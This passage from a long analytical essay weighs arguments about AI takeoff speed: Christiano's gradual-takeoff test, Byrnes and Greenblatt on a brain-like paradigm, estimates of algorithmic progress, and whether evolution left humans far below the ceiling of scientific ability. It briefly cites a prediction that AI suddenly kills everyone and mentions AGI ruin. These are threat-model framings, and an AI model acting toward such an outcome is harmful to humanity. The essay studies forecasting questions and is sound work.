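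A world that passed this test could still change very quickly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI output grows from equal to human output to three times as large, which raises the total from two to four times human output. Four years before that year began, AI was producing only about 1% as much as humans. AI growth alone almost doubles the total over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling. Christiano's forecast would therefore come true even though AI had grown from about 1% to three-quarters of the economy in five years.

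If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the forecast would fail. Total output would first double within a year when AI went from half of human output to twice it. Over the previous four years, the total would have grown by only about 70%, even counting ordinary growth in human output. So in this simple model, takeoff is gradual if AI output triples each year and sudden if it quadruples.

*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, which discusses the kind of model Davidson uses, estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's intellectual tasks to all of them. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, it gives about a 25% chance that this will take less than a year, about a 50% chance that it will take less than three years, and about an 80% chance that it will take less than ten.

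Yudkowsky expects world output to fail the test, partly for reasons that have little to do with how smoothly AI improves. In "Yudkowsky and Christiano", their discussion of the test, he predicts that growth will stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Regulators may keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the cars work. He says researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would hardly help. World output therefore might not reflect most of a gradual rise in AI's ability.

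He also thinks the existence of slightly worse versions may not be much comfort. The first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, in 1942, was itself the almost-working version an hour earlier. The Wright brothers built prototypes too, but none was a working aeroplane with a fifth of the final one's speed. Astral Codex Ten adds an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 would lead to a minor paper, while going from 66 to 200 would change the whole of society.

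Christiano's principle also depends on many people trying to build the same thing. That is true of language models, which dozens of companies compete to improve, but much less true of Byrnes's new paradigm, which he expects to look like a minor research topic until shortly before the end. Rohin Shah, another researcher in the MIRI conversations, was not convinced that AI had an equivalent of nuclear fission, which gave people a specific reason to expect a jump in explosives. He thought one of the main questions in the disagreement was whether general intelligence differs in kind from what neural networks already do.

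### What the bottleneck could be

Christiano's side can argue that speed, scale and copying will help AI before it reaches human level by making up for its weaknesses, leaving no unused advantages to produce a sudden rise afterwards. Byrnes answers that this could be true of any one advantage but not of all of them. He argues that gradual progress requires a problem that is slow to fix, one that lets the new AI do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one.

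He adds that once people broadly understood how the brain figures things out, about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers would help them with the details. This assumes that researchers would quickly find the right details in those papers, although no one has yet got the main idea from them.

Greenblatt suggests that the bottleneck would be efficiency. He expects the first useful version of a brain-like system to need perhaps 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and he thinks closing that gap will take a while. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a far more powerful cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research. The new method might also start out as an addition to language models, and its benefits would then appear as improvements to existing products.

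This is a plausible answer to Byrnes's challenge, but it may not slow things down much. Greenblatt puts a human lifetime of brain activity at roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so his inefficient first version would need about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, around 15 times as much as GPT-4. The largest AI companies can afford that, and Greenblatt notes that developers could scale up quickly if the data centres built for language models were still available. His objection is therefore stronger against Byrnes's picture of a small unknown group than against a fast rise inside a large company.

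Greenblatt also disputes the lesson of AlphaZero. Go and chess programs took many years to improve from ordinary to champion level. He estimates that multiplying AlphaZero's compute by ten improved its play by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill. A skilled player is about 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program would be about 7.5 above it, so going from one to the other takes roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. For the AIs that eventually match top human experts, he expects only 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. If that rate held throughout, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

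The critic who suggested that the brain's method might combine 20 innovations also described another possible bottleneck. A team that had found only some of them might have an AGI that was incredibly expensive to run, or one about as capable as an unskilled worker. Byrnes replied that a system missing some of the parts wouldn't do anything impressive, so his 30 person-years would begin only after the rest were found. His reply is consistent, but it moves the hard work to an earlier stage without showing that there is less of it.

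Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree most clearly about imitation. Greenblatt thinks developers would train an early brain-like system on a huge amount of human writing because it would make a weak version useful sooner, even if brains don't learn that way. Byrnes thinks this would interfere with the system's learning. When a person hears a sentence she doesn't understand, she asks what it means. If her brain made her repeat the sentence whenever the same situation came up, she would probably understand less.

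Byrnes then compared language models to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison suggests a rather different future from the one Byrnes predicts. In that future, language models would first automate a substantial part of human work, and the new paradigm would then overtake the best humans over a year or two, using vast computing resources. The rise would still be sharp, but it would begin after AI had already changed the world.

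### What followed the Transformer

Both sides can look for evidence in the years since the Transformer. If a good idea in machine learning gets close to its limit quickly, little work should remain after the next one, but if thousands of later improvements made the Transformer many times more efficient, the next discovery will probably need thousands too.

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes asked Greenblatt what the improvements to language models consisted of. Greenblatt replied that much of this was secret and that nobody had a good account of progress since GPT-3. Byrnes then looked into it himself and published *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* in February 2026. He says in it that he wrote it quickly and has no experience training language models.

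He concludes that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten, not counting the Transformer and the corrected rules for choosing a model's size. Mixture of experts contributes a factor of two or three. Five other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested together contribute less than a factor of 1.5, and he allows a factor of two for tricks they left out. Multiplying the upper figures gives 9. He first estimated the total at 3 to 5 and raised it after readers objected.

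He checked this against nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, by Karpathy's estimate. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, which takes three hours on eight H100s. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, or by half every nine months. Byrnes suggests that the saving might divide up like this:

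| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 |
| Code that makes better use of the chips | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |
| Total | 600 |

GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the table covers only what came after that discovery. The largest factor in the table is data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while Karpathy used a carefully chosen collection of educational pages, which helps a lot on tests of knowledge. The split is only Byrnes's guess at numbers that would fit, and he says he didn't check it in detail. An experimenter could test it by training nanochat on GPT-2's data, or by training GPT-2's design on nanochat's data.

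Some people in the industry report much faster progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic improvements were cutting the compute needed for a given result about fourfold a year. Byrnes calculates that this implies a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, even if the rate was lower in earlier years. He suspects that the figure counts some gains twice. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that connecting them all reduces the share of their capacity it can use from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore the share to 60%. If the company counts that as a 1.5-fold improvement in its algorithms and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it has counted the same gain twice. But Amodei knows far more than Byrnes does about how Anthropic trains its models, and Byrnes says he is still confused about what the figure includes.

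Byrnes's estimate may also be too low because it uses a factor of only 3 for mixture of experts. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which the advantage of mixture of experts grows with compute. The advantage is 7-fold in one paper, for models trained with 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and 20-fold in the other, for 10<sup>20</sup>. Using these figures instead of 3 would raise Byrnes's total from 9 to 21 or 60.

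Even a 60-fold improvement over eight years is modest compared with the growth in spending on AI. So the history of the Transformer supports Byrnes's view that the core of a paradigm doesn't need endless refinement. But it also counts against his forecast, because the Transformer didn't lead to superintelligence within 30 person-years. Thousands of people have spent years gathering data, building data centres, and training models to follow instructions and to reason, and the models became useful in stages, as Christiano would expect. Most of this work doesn't appear in a table of the resources needed to reproduce GPT-2, because its purpose was to do things that GPT-2 couldn't do.

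### Catching up with earlier models

Other measurements seem to show that huge improvements followed the Transformer. A newsletter from Epoch AI gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The newsletter describes this as hard to believe, because the two designs aren't very different.

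An analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 estimated even faster progress. For each of a series of scores on a combined index of tests, it tracked how quickly the least training compute any model had used to reach that score fell. This minimum fell 16-fold a year for the typical score and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average of all the scores.

The rates for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Critics said this showed the method was unreliable, since some of the trend lines were fitted to only two or three models. One critic also objected that a couple of models had used unusually large amounts of compute, which would make their successors look efficient. The analyst removed those models, and the figures became 16- and 44-fold, so the critic withdrew that objection. Other problems remain. Later models may have been trained on questions like those in the tests,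 and many reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to use. The analyst's own forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% chance of falling between 2- and 200-fold.

A larger problem here is that this method measures how little compute developers need to repeat what somebody has already done, which is easier than doing it first. Developers repeating a result know that it's possible, may know roughly how to do it, and can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation. The newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from, with about 3% of the training compute. That saving of more than 30-fold was possible only because someone had already trained the larger model. A team working on a new paradigm would have no stronger system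 of the same kind to copy.

Catch-up rates do matter after the first success. If training costs fell 20-fold a year, a system that took $1 billion to train would cost $50 million after one year and $2.5 million after two. Many others could soon afford to use a discovery that only a giant company could use at first.

Growth in compute explains another part of the apparent progress. Using results from Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought estimates the total efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400-fold if compute grows as it did, but only 155-fold if compute stays at 10<sup>18</sup> operations. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, which is consistent with Byrnes's view that few later changes to the algorithm mattered much at a fixed scale.

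To show what a late discovery might look like, Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had found the Transformer by 2026. At today's scale, even a very badly built Transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, while a good one would be 1,000 times as efficient. Developers would notice the bad one immediately and still have a tenfold improvement to make. A first version can therefore be crude, as Christiano expects, but far better than anything before it.

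### If the new paradigm needs less data and compute

Byrnes thinks his paradigm would leave even less to do than the Transformer did, because so much of the work on language models has gone into data and computing. A system that figured things out for itself wouldn't need a better collection of human text, so the factor of 8 in his table would disappear. If training took two weeks on ten chips, nobody would have to spend years learning to run tens of thousands of chips together. Researchers could also do many full-scale training runs a year, learning from each before starting the next, whereas developers of language models can afford very few.

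The remaining gains in the table are the factor of 5 from a better algorithm and perhaps some of the 2.5 from better code, or about 12-fold at most. A team could make up for that without any research by renting 120 chips instead of ten. If brain-like AI really needs this little computing power, an inefficient first version would be almost as dangerous as an optimized one.

But this argument assumes that the new paradigm will need little compute from the beginning. The brain shows that an efficient general learner can exist, but the first one people build may be far less efficient. If Greenblatt is right that it will start out 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, each full training run will again occupy a large data centre, and experiments will again be slow and expensive. Byrnes might reply that researchers would fix the worst inefficiencies while the method was still obscure. They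 could do this on small models, but only if the method produced results there that were worth improving.

A system that needs less human text may still need just as much experience. Byrnes expects the finished system to master a new subject in about a day by reading and by trying things out in code, but it would still have to wait for customers to respond and for chemical reactions to finish.

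## Whether humans were selected for science, and what follows if not

If AI reaches human level in science, how much further it can go depends on how good human scientists are compared with what is possible. Bensinger thinks they are poor, because of how the human brain evolved. His argument runs like this:

1. Natural selection never directly favoured ability in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.
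2. An ability that selection never favoured is usually far from the best possible.
3. Engineers can optimise a machine for these subjects directly.

So a machine built for science could be far better at it than any person. This conclusion depends on the claim about unselected abilities, which Bensinger never states explicitly.

*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* describes our ancestors' brains as solving local problems, such as avoiding poisonous berries and getting powerful groups to act in ways that helped spread one's own genes. Solving these problems happened to produce fairly general reasoning, and science came much later as a by-product.

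### What natural selection did favour

Evolution did give people a rough sense of number. Izard, Sann and colleagues (2009), in *Newborn infants perceive abstract numbers*, played sequences of sounds to newborn babies and showed them pictures of 4 to 18 objects. The babies looked longer at pictures whose number matched the sounds, before anyone could have taught them to count.

This number sense is coarse. Newborns can tell two numbers apart only if one is about three times the other, according to Coubart (2014). At six months, babies can tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12, and by nine months they can distinguish numbers in a ratio of two to three. Monkeys perform much like humans on such tasks and use the same part of the brain, according to *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*. People can also recognise up to four or five objects exactly at a glance. Beyond that,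 exact numbers depend on language and culture. *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Number Sense* describes chimpanzees that learned to put numerals in order and crows that learned to peck the number of times a numeral indicates, but only after long training. So Bensinger's example of what selection provided, telling four objects from five, is about right.

Selection probably also favoured reasoning about causes, tools and other people. Our ancestors were making stone tools more than 2.5 million years ago, and making a good hand axe takes a planned series of blows, each preparing the stone for the next. Babies a few months old look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another, as if they expected it to stop.

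Some of the evidence on social reasoning comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. People see four cards and have to choose which to turn over to check a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Usually, fewer than a quarter choose correctly. About three-quarters do when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, although the logic is the same. The psychologist Leda Cosmides concluded that humans evolved a special ability to catch cheats. Other psychologists think the drinking rule is easier because it is more familiar, or because its wording makes the relevant cards more obvious.

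Writing is about 5,000 years old, or 200 generations, and experimental science is about 400 years old, or 16 generations. Bensinger thinks both periods are too short for evolution to have done much. He is clearly right about science, but less clearly about writing. If a variant makes up 10% of the copies of a gene in a population, and each copy gives its carrier 1% more surviving children, it will make up 11.5% after 16 generations and about 45% after 200. So 5,000 years is long enough for a real change if good readers have more children, though very few people could read for most of that time.

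### Tracking as an early form of science

Louis Liebenberg, a South African who has spent decades studying hunters in the Kalahari desert, thinks selection did favour scientific reasoning. In *Tracking Science*, Liebenberg (2013) argues that hunter-gatherers needed it to find food. He offers this as an answer to a puzzle he names after Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin. The puzzle is how evolution could produce a brain that can do physics and mathematics if nobody needed them.

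He divides tracking into simple, systematic and speculative kinds. In simple tracking, the hunter follows clear prints. In systematic tracking, he pieces together fainter signs, such as bent grass, until he knows what the animal was doing. In speculative tracking, when the signs run out, he guesses what the animal was trying to do, works out where that would have taken it, and looks for tracks there. If he finds none, he needs a new guess. Philosophers call this the hypothetico-deductive method, and many consider it the core of science.

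*The Paleolithic Origin of Science and Philosophy in the Art of Tracking* (2016) describes a 2001 video of Karoha Langwane, a tracker from the central Kalahari, chasing a kudu, a kind of antelope, for eight hours. A kudu is much faster than a person over short distances, so the hunter has to keep finding it by its tracks before it can rest and cool down. Eventually it collapses from heat and exhaustion. The article suggests that this kind of hunting goes back two million years, although archaeologists disagree about how common it was. *The Origin of Science* (Liebenberg, 2013) suggests more cautiously that science may have evolved more than a hundred thousand years ago.

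Liebenberg accepts in *The CyberTracker Story* (2026) that he must show that tracking involves the same reasoning as physics and mathematics. He has a good case for some of physics, since physicists also infer things they can't see from the traces those things leave. His case for mathematics is much weaker, because tracking doesn't require large exact numbers or long proofs. Trackers also reason about animals they have watched all their lives and find out within hours whether they were right, while a physicist may study things unlike anything in everyday life and wait decades for a test. However well today's trackers reason, they may be using a general ability that evolved for some other purpose.

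Selection probably gave humans some aptitude for science. It may well have favoured people who could guess at hidden causes and check their guesses. If so, humans should be better adapted to forming hypotheses than to algebra.

### Ancient DNA and test scores

DNA from old skeletons is more direct evidence of what selection has favoured recently. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They tested whether each of 9.7 million gene variants had become steadily more or less common, by more than migration, mixing and chance could explain. They found 479 places in the genome where selection was more than 99% likely.

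Most of these had no obvious link to thinking. The clearest concentration was in variants that affect the blood and the immune system. But mental traits depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects, which are hard to detect one by one, so the team also used polygenic scores. A polygenic score adds up a person's variants, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with a trait in people today. Over 10,000 years, the average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations, and the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63.

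David Reich, the Harvard geneticist whose laboratory did the work, said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution* that selection on the test-score variants was strongest between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago. It ran at about two standard deviations per 10,000 years, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations over that period. His team found no sign of it in the last 2,000 years.

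A rise of one standard deviation in the score predicts a much smaller rise in intelligence. If the score explains a tenth of the variation in test results, a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score predicts a rise of only 0.74 × √0.1, or about 0.23, standard deviations in the results, which is about 3.5 IQ points. The true change could be larger, because variants missing from the score may have shifted too. The calculation also assumes that the variants had the same effects in the past. *Testing for differences in polygenic scores in the presence of confounding* lists, among the conditions for using such scores, that people live in environments similar to those of the people in the original study, and Bronze Age farmers clearly did not.

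The scores may also be misleading. If northern Europeans were taller than southern Europeans only because they ate better, any variant that happened to be more common in the north would look like a variant for tallness. *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* recounts how geneticists made this mistake and believed for about ten years that selection had changed Europeans' height. In 2019, researchers showed that the mistake explained all or nearly all of the evidence.

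Geneticists can avoid much of this problem by comparing members of the same family, who share most of their background. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, which the same essay discusses, compared estimates made this way with the standard ones. For cognitive performance, more than 60% of the variation in the standard estimates was unrelated to the within-family estimates, compared with about 10% for height.

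When Akbari and colleagues corrected for ancestry, a very strong trend in height was no longer significant. The schooling score still trended upward when they recalculated it with estimates from East Asia, where patterns of ancestry are unrelated to those in Europe. With estimates from within families, the trend was weaker but still visible. So there probably was some selection on the variants in the schooling score.

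The target of the selection is much harder to identify. The team found no trend in the score for brain volume, and could not tell whether selection had acted on the part of schooling that reflects cognitive ability or the part that reflects other qualities. Many of the same variants are also associated with a lower risk of diabetes. Reich guesses that selection favoured a general tendency to plan ahead and delay rewards, though he calls this hand-waving. Such a tendency could favour having fewer children and investing more in each, which is an advantage in some conditions but not in others.

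In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist Hawks calls the use of these scores the most controversial part of the study. He warns that a score may not mean the same thing in an ancient population. Many of the variants in a score have no effect themselves but mark nearby variants that do. Thousands of years ago, the same markers may have accompanied different variants.

Researchers disagree even about the direction of selection today. A 2017 Icelandic study found that the average genetic score for schooling had been falling by about 0.1 standard deviations a century. But in the family-based data, genetic variants associated with better cognitive performance are also associated with having more children.

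Even if we accept all the ancient results, they don't show selection for science. The rise had ended by about 2,000 years ago, long before Galileo, and few of the people involved could read. The results do suggest that the human brain still had room for improvement, because selection could not have raised the score if our ancestors had already had the best possible combination of variants for this kind of ability.

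### How good a by-product can be

Selection improves traits that affect survival and reproduction. It improves a by-product only to the extent that it shares parts with a useful trait. Humans can learn to swim, for example, but even the fastest swim at little more than 2 metres a second, and a dolphin can swim three or four times as fast.

But reading is also a by-product, and people are very good at it. The French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene attributes this to what he calls neuronal recycling, in which inventions such as reading and arithmetic take over brain circuits that evolved for something similar and inherit some of their quirks. Literate adults recognise words with roughly the same patch of the left visual cortex, whether they read English or Chinese. This patch can't have evolved for reading, and in people who never learned to read it responds to such things as faces and objects.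 The visual system tends to treat an object and its mirror image as the same thing, which helps people recognise a tiger from either side but makes it harder for children to tell *b* from *d*.

Mathematics seems to reuse the number sense in the same way. Children learn to connect number symbols with their existing sense of quantity, as *Innate or Acquired?* explains. In 2016, Marie Amalric and Dehaene scanned 15 professional mathematicians while they judged advanced statements in fields such as algebra and topology. The active brain areas overlapped with those used for simple numbers and hardly at all with those used for language.

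People have also adapted their inventions to the brain. They replaced Roman numerals with digits whose position shows their value, and long verbal arguments with equations. A by-product can even end up better than the ability it grew out of. For example, adults read silently at about 240 words a minute but usually talk at about 150.

How good people are at a by-product ability therefore depends on how closely it resembles an evolved one and how far they can adapt the task to suit themselves. Reading does well on both counts, multiplying two seven-digit numbers in one's head does badly, and much of science falls in between. AI Impacts surveyed jumps in technology, but nobody has done the same for by-products in general, so the claim that they are "usually" far from the best possible is an educated guess.

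Selection for an ability doesn't guarantee excellence at it. Eyes have been evolving for more than 500 million years, but ours have a blind spot, and telescopes and thermal cameras detect things no animal can see. Machines might therefore far exceed us in science even if evolution had long selected us for it. The history of selection is better evidence about which human abilities are weakest than about whether machines can beat us.

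### Moravec's observation

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He argued that animals are extremely good at seeing and moving because they have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve these skills. In his view, abstract thought is much more recent, and it seems harder than seeing only because we are still bad at it.

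If he was right, machines should overtake us first in the skills where humans are furthest from the ceiling. The early history fits this well. Blaise Pascal built a mechanical calculator in the 1640s, and Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no robot could cross a cluttered room as well as a toddler.

The record up to 2026 is more mixed. AI now finds and proves new theorems, while people still do nearly all the world's plumbing, nursing and cleaning. But machines have also become much better at some skills that evolved long ago. By 2015, neural networks could label photographs about as accurately as people on a standard test, roughly a decade before they could do original research in mathematics. If the age of a skill were the main factor, recognising objects should have been one of the last skills machines learned. A two-legged Boston Dynamics robot did a backflip in 2017,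 and driverless taxis carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities.

The supply of training data explains this order at least as well. The internet contains billions of photographs and a huge amount of mathematical text, but almost no record of what a plumber's hands feel. Software can also check a proof in seconds, whereas a robot practising on real pipes is slow and breaks things. If this explanation is right, AI's success in mathematics doesn't show that humans are especially bad at it. Moravec's observation therefore only moderately supports the claim that humans are weakest at the tasks natural selection shaped us for least.

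Bensinger only partly agrees with Moravec. In MIRI's essay, he gives two examples of work he expects people to automate only once they have STEM-level AGI, if ever: matching a smart human across a whole field of science, and performing open-heart surgery in an ordinary, messy operating theatre. On Moravec's view, the science should be automated well before the surgery.

### What engineers can do that evolution couldn't

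Natural selection gets very little information from each life, because it acts only on how many descendants someone leaves, and luck has a large effect on that. Akbari and colleagues estimate that steady selection in one direction caused only about 2% of the changes in how common gene variants were. The rest came from chance and from selection that kept changing direction.

Training a neural network is much more direct than natural selection. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, it adjusted the model's weights roughly 100,000 times. That is fewer than the about 240,000 generations since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, assuming 25 years per generation. But each adjustment changed 175 billion weights at once, in directions calculated to reduce the model's errors. Developers can also reward a model for solving problems in physics or mathematics, whereas humans were never selected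 for solving them.

Engineers also have fewer hardware constraints than evolution did. A human brain has to grow from a single cell, fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. Engineers can connect a model to a calculator or a proof checker, and they can restore the previous version if a change makes the model worse. Bensinger says people often cite such tools as a reason to hope that engineers can give AI the goals they want, although evolution failed to do this with us. He thinks the tools are also a reason to expect greater ability, if engineers aim for it.

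However, engineers can optimise directly only for what they can measure. They can easily check whether a proof is correct, but not whether a question is worth ten years of someone's work. A machine might therefore far surpass us at solving problems while improving more slowly at choosing them.

Another objection is that today's models learn from human writing, so they inherit human methods, including any that exist only because of our limitations. Mathematicians break long proofs into short lemmas partly because nobody can keep a whole proof in mind. A model trained on their papers will learn to do the same, even if it could work in a way that no person could follow.

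Bensinger replies that a system can imitate people without being like a person inside, just as a weather model can predict clouds without being a cloud. If a model became good enough at imitation to do very advanced science, he would expect to find a complicated and alien process inside it, which might also be good at many other things. Yudkowsky added in 2023 that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. A chemist can report the result of an experiment just by watching it, but predicting the result requires understanding the chemistry.

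This shows that imitation doesn't impose a strict ceiling at human level, but not that training on text will take models far above it. Training on text doesn't reward a model for using a better method than the author's if that method makes it worse at predicting the author's words. Reinforcement learning removes this restriction where software can check the answer, because any method that works is rewarded. We should therefore expect models to depart from human methods first in mathematics and programming, and to keep using human methods longer in subjects where checking a result requires an experiment or an expert.

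### The same history in two arguments

Christiano uses the same history to argue that AI progress will be gradual. In his view, our ancestors gained technology suddenly only because selection had not been favouring it, whereas AI developers are deliberately working towards it. Bensinger uses the history to argue that humans are far from the ceiling. The two conclusions are compatible, since Christiano's is about how smoothly AI will improve and Bensinger's is about how much it can improve.

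If both are right, AI will improve steadily from a poor scientist to an average one and then to an excellent one. There is no particular reason it would slow down at the level of the best human scientists, because that level would only be a by-product of our ancestors' other needs. Someone who accepts Christiano's account of human evolution therefore has a reason to expect AI to pass us by a wide margin, even if it never makes a sudden jump.

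If Liebenberg is right that selection favoured scientific reasoning for more than a hundred thousand years, humans might be closer to the ceiling than Bensinger thinks. Christiano would also have to explain why an ability that selection had been improving for so long led to such a sudden rise in technology.

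## Human cognitive limits and the limits on any reasoner

Psychologists and neuroscientists have measured how much people can hold in mind, how fast they can take in information and how much energy their brains use. Machines can hold more, take in information faster and use far more power. But a human limit supports Bensinger's claim only if it still holds scientists back when they have paper, computers and colleagues. Other limits, such as the unpredictability of the weather, would hold back any reasoner.

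### How much a person can hold in mind

Working memory is what a person can keep in mind and work on at once. The American psychologist Nelson Cowan has argued since 2001 that it holds only about four items. An item can be a familiar group, or "chunk". The letters C, I and A are three items to someone who has never heard of the CIA, but one to most adults.

Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, tested how far grouping can raise this limit. They showed people up to four sets of three items, such as three colours followed by three shapes, and asked them to recall everything in order. When there were pauses between the sets, people gained 2.77 items from the later sets for each item they lost from the first, as if they were storing almost a whole set in the space of one item. Without the pauses, they gained only 1.44.

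The limit also depends on the material. People can recall about eight digits or six words, but only one or two shaded cubes, according to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*. Psychologists still disagree about how to measure the limit. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) compares Cowan's model with another in which the limit is seven.

In a 2005 experiment closer to scientific work, the psychologist Graeme Halford and his colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on all the others. Accuracy fell when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five variables people did no better than chance.

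Practice can raise the limit, but only for the kind of material practised. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan mention a man who learned to recall about 80 digits after a year of practice. He was a keen runner and remembered many of the digits as race times. When tested on letters instead, he could recall only about six.

Paper and notation help much more. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example from Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics in which definitions build on earlier ones. A definition written out in full gets exponentially longer with each layer beneath it, but the version people read stays about the same length. This lets a mathematician treat a very complicated object as a single item.

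But someone must first find a good way to group the parts, and some problems may not have one. A machine with a larger working memory should have its greatest advantage on problems where no good grouping is known. A language model can attend to everything in its context window, which is the text available to it at one time. Since 2024, some models' context windows have held about 750,000 words, although models use long inputs less reliably than short ones.

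### Ten bits a second

People also take in and act on information slowly. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate the rate at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For example, a good typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist processes about 10 bits a second.

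Finger speed might be what limits the typist, so Zheng and Meister also look at people who solve Rubik's cubes blindfolded. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible positions, so he took in about 65 bits, at about 12 bits a second. The rate for the record in memorising a shuffled pack of cards is about 18 bits a second. Their figure of ten bits a second is a rough one, and their table also gives 39 for speech and between 28 and 45 for reading. All these rates are far below the 1.6 billion or so bits a second that the light-sensitive cells of one eye can send.

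According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Science depends mostly on deliberate thought, so those higher rates mostly don't apply to it.

More importantly, the figure measures how fast people make choices but not how hard those choices are. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes it as how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second. A physicist who thinks for a year and then writes down a short, correct equation has an extremely low bit rate. So a machine with a thousand times the bit rate won't necessarily be a thousand times better at physics.

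The limit does matter for reading. At 240 words a minute, an 8,000-word paper takes 33 minutes. Someone who read eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would finish about 3,600 papers, while journals publish around three million a year. Search engines help scientists choose what to read, and a team can divide up the reading, but its members then have to tell one another what they found. A machine can read the whole literature of a field.

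Elon Musk hopes to get round this limit by connecting brains directly to computers. But a faster connection would not speed up thinking itself, and Scientific American suggests that he would probably be disappointed, because people also make decisions and imagine things at about 10 bits a second.

### Slow cells and a small power supply

In *Brain Efficiency*, the engineer Jacob Cannell compares the speeds of the parts of brains and computers. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and their signals travel at up to 100 metres a second. Computer chips run at about a billion cycles a second and their signals travel at about half the speed of light, both roughly a million times faster. A typical neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second. People can recognise an object in half a second, which leaves time for only about a hundred sequential steps, so the brain must do most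 of its work in parallel.

A chip's parts are much faster than the brain's, but a chip has to do in turn much of what the brain's synapses do at once, so AI doesn't think a million times faster. A language model that writes 75 words a second is about 30 times as fast as a person talking. An AI that thought 30 times as fast as a person would still do a year's human thinking in 12 days. Humans can't speed up their neurons, but they can hand calculations to a computer or share the work among a team. A team gains little, though, when each step depends on the one before.

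The brain's power supply is small too. Estimates run from 10 to 20 watts, and *Information Thermodynamics* reports that the energy a brain needs rises in proportion to its number of neurons. Doubling the neurons in a 20-watt brain would therefore take another 400 or so kilocalories a day, which is easy to supply now but would have been a serious burden for our ancestors. Xie and Alanwar add that the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy for communication between neurons as for computation, so a brain has to use signals sparingly.

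The birth canal may also have limited brain size, although some anthropologists think the mother's metabolism is the tighter limit, since by nine months the baby needs almost as much energy as she can supply. Neither limit applies to a machine. Caesarean births and plentiful food have relaxed both for humans, but too recently for evolution to have enlarged the brain in response.

Scientists can get more brainpower by working together. Fifty scientists' brains use about 1,000 watts in total, but they can't combine their brainpower the way one brain combines its parts. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a brain. If each carries 10 bits a second, which is Zheng and Meister's estimate for a typical neuron in the cortex, the halves can exchange 2 billion bits a second, compared with about 39 bits a second for two people talking.

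### How far genes could take a human brain

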